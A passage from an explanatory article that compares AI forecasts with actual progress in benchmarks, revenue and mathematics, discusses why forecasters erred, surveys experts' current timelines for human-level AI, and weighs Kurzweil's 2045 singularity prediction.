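| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
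| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

The researchers made the last of these forecasts in December 2024, and what they expected to take about thirty years took less than two. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

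Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 there was too little data to tell whether this would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so small early gains on a hard test don't mean that progress is slow.

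Not every forecast underestimated the pace of change. Todd predicted that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI found that forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated the score on a test of computer hacking by 20 percentage points.

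Optimists have long misjudged the pace too. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analyze five cases, including Kurzweil's book and the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The organizers hoped for a significant advance in one summer.

More recently, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judged that four of five prominent forecasts had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The successful forecast was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site chooses the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five are too few to give a reliable success rate.

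These failures fit Todd's description of company leaders, several of whom predicted the right developments but expected them too soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by late 2025. That did not happen, but a year later AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Todd suggests that anyone who allowed six to eighteen months for the leaders' six-month predictions would have forecast well.

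### What experts expect now

Some leading researchers expect human-level AI on about Kurzweil's schedule. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a less demanding kind of general intelligence, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

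Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

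The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts cover different events, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. A machine could have ordinary human mental abilities in 2028, while full automation might still need better robots, more factories and many more chips. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, since Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

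Hassabis and Legg have spent their careers building AI, so they know a great deal about it but may also be too optimistic. If human-level AI took up to three times as long as Hassabis estimated, as happened with some of the leaders' short-term predictions, it would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But Todd's threefold rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it works for longer ones.

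### What a few good years can show about 2045

AI's progress over the last two years is strong evidence against forecasts that it would barely improve. It is much weaker evidence about 2045, because a trend that will level off in the 2030s can look the same today as one that will continue.

Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for the errors of technological trends, forecasts based on shorter records have larger errors. If a typical year's shock is about 20%, a 19-year forecast based on 25 years of data is typically wrong by a factor of about three. With two years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 17. The recent acceleration in AI is therefore a poor basis for a forecast of 2045, even if the trend never changes. Kurzweil's chart of computing power covers a much longer period, but it measures hardware, not intelligence.

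Kurzweil's record is also weaker for longer-range predictions. Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% of his ten-year predictions true or mostly true, but only 24% of his twenty-year ones. The two sets cover different subjects, so the difference may not be due to time alone. Kurzweil chose 2045 in a book published forty years earlier, and nobody has yet been able to score any of his forecasts that far ahead.

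The bet with Kapor will give a clearer result by the end of 2029. If Kurzweil wins, a machine will have matched people in conversation by a date he chose thirty years earlier, which would be a remarkable success. His singularity would still require machines to reach a billion times the capacity of all human brains in the following sixteen years.
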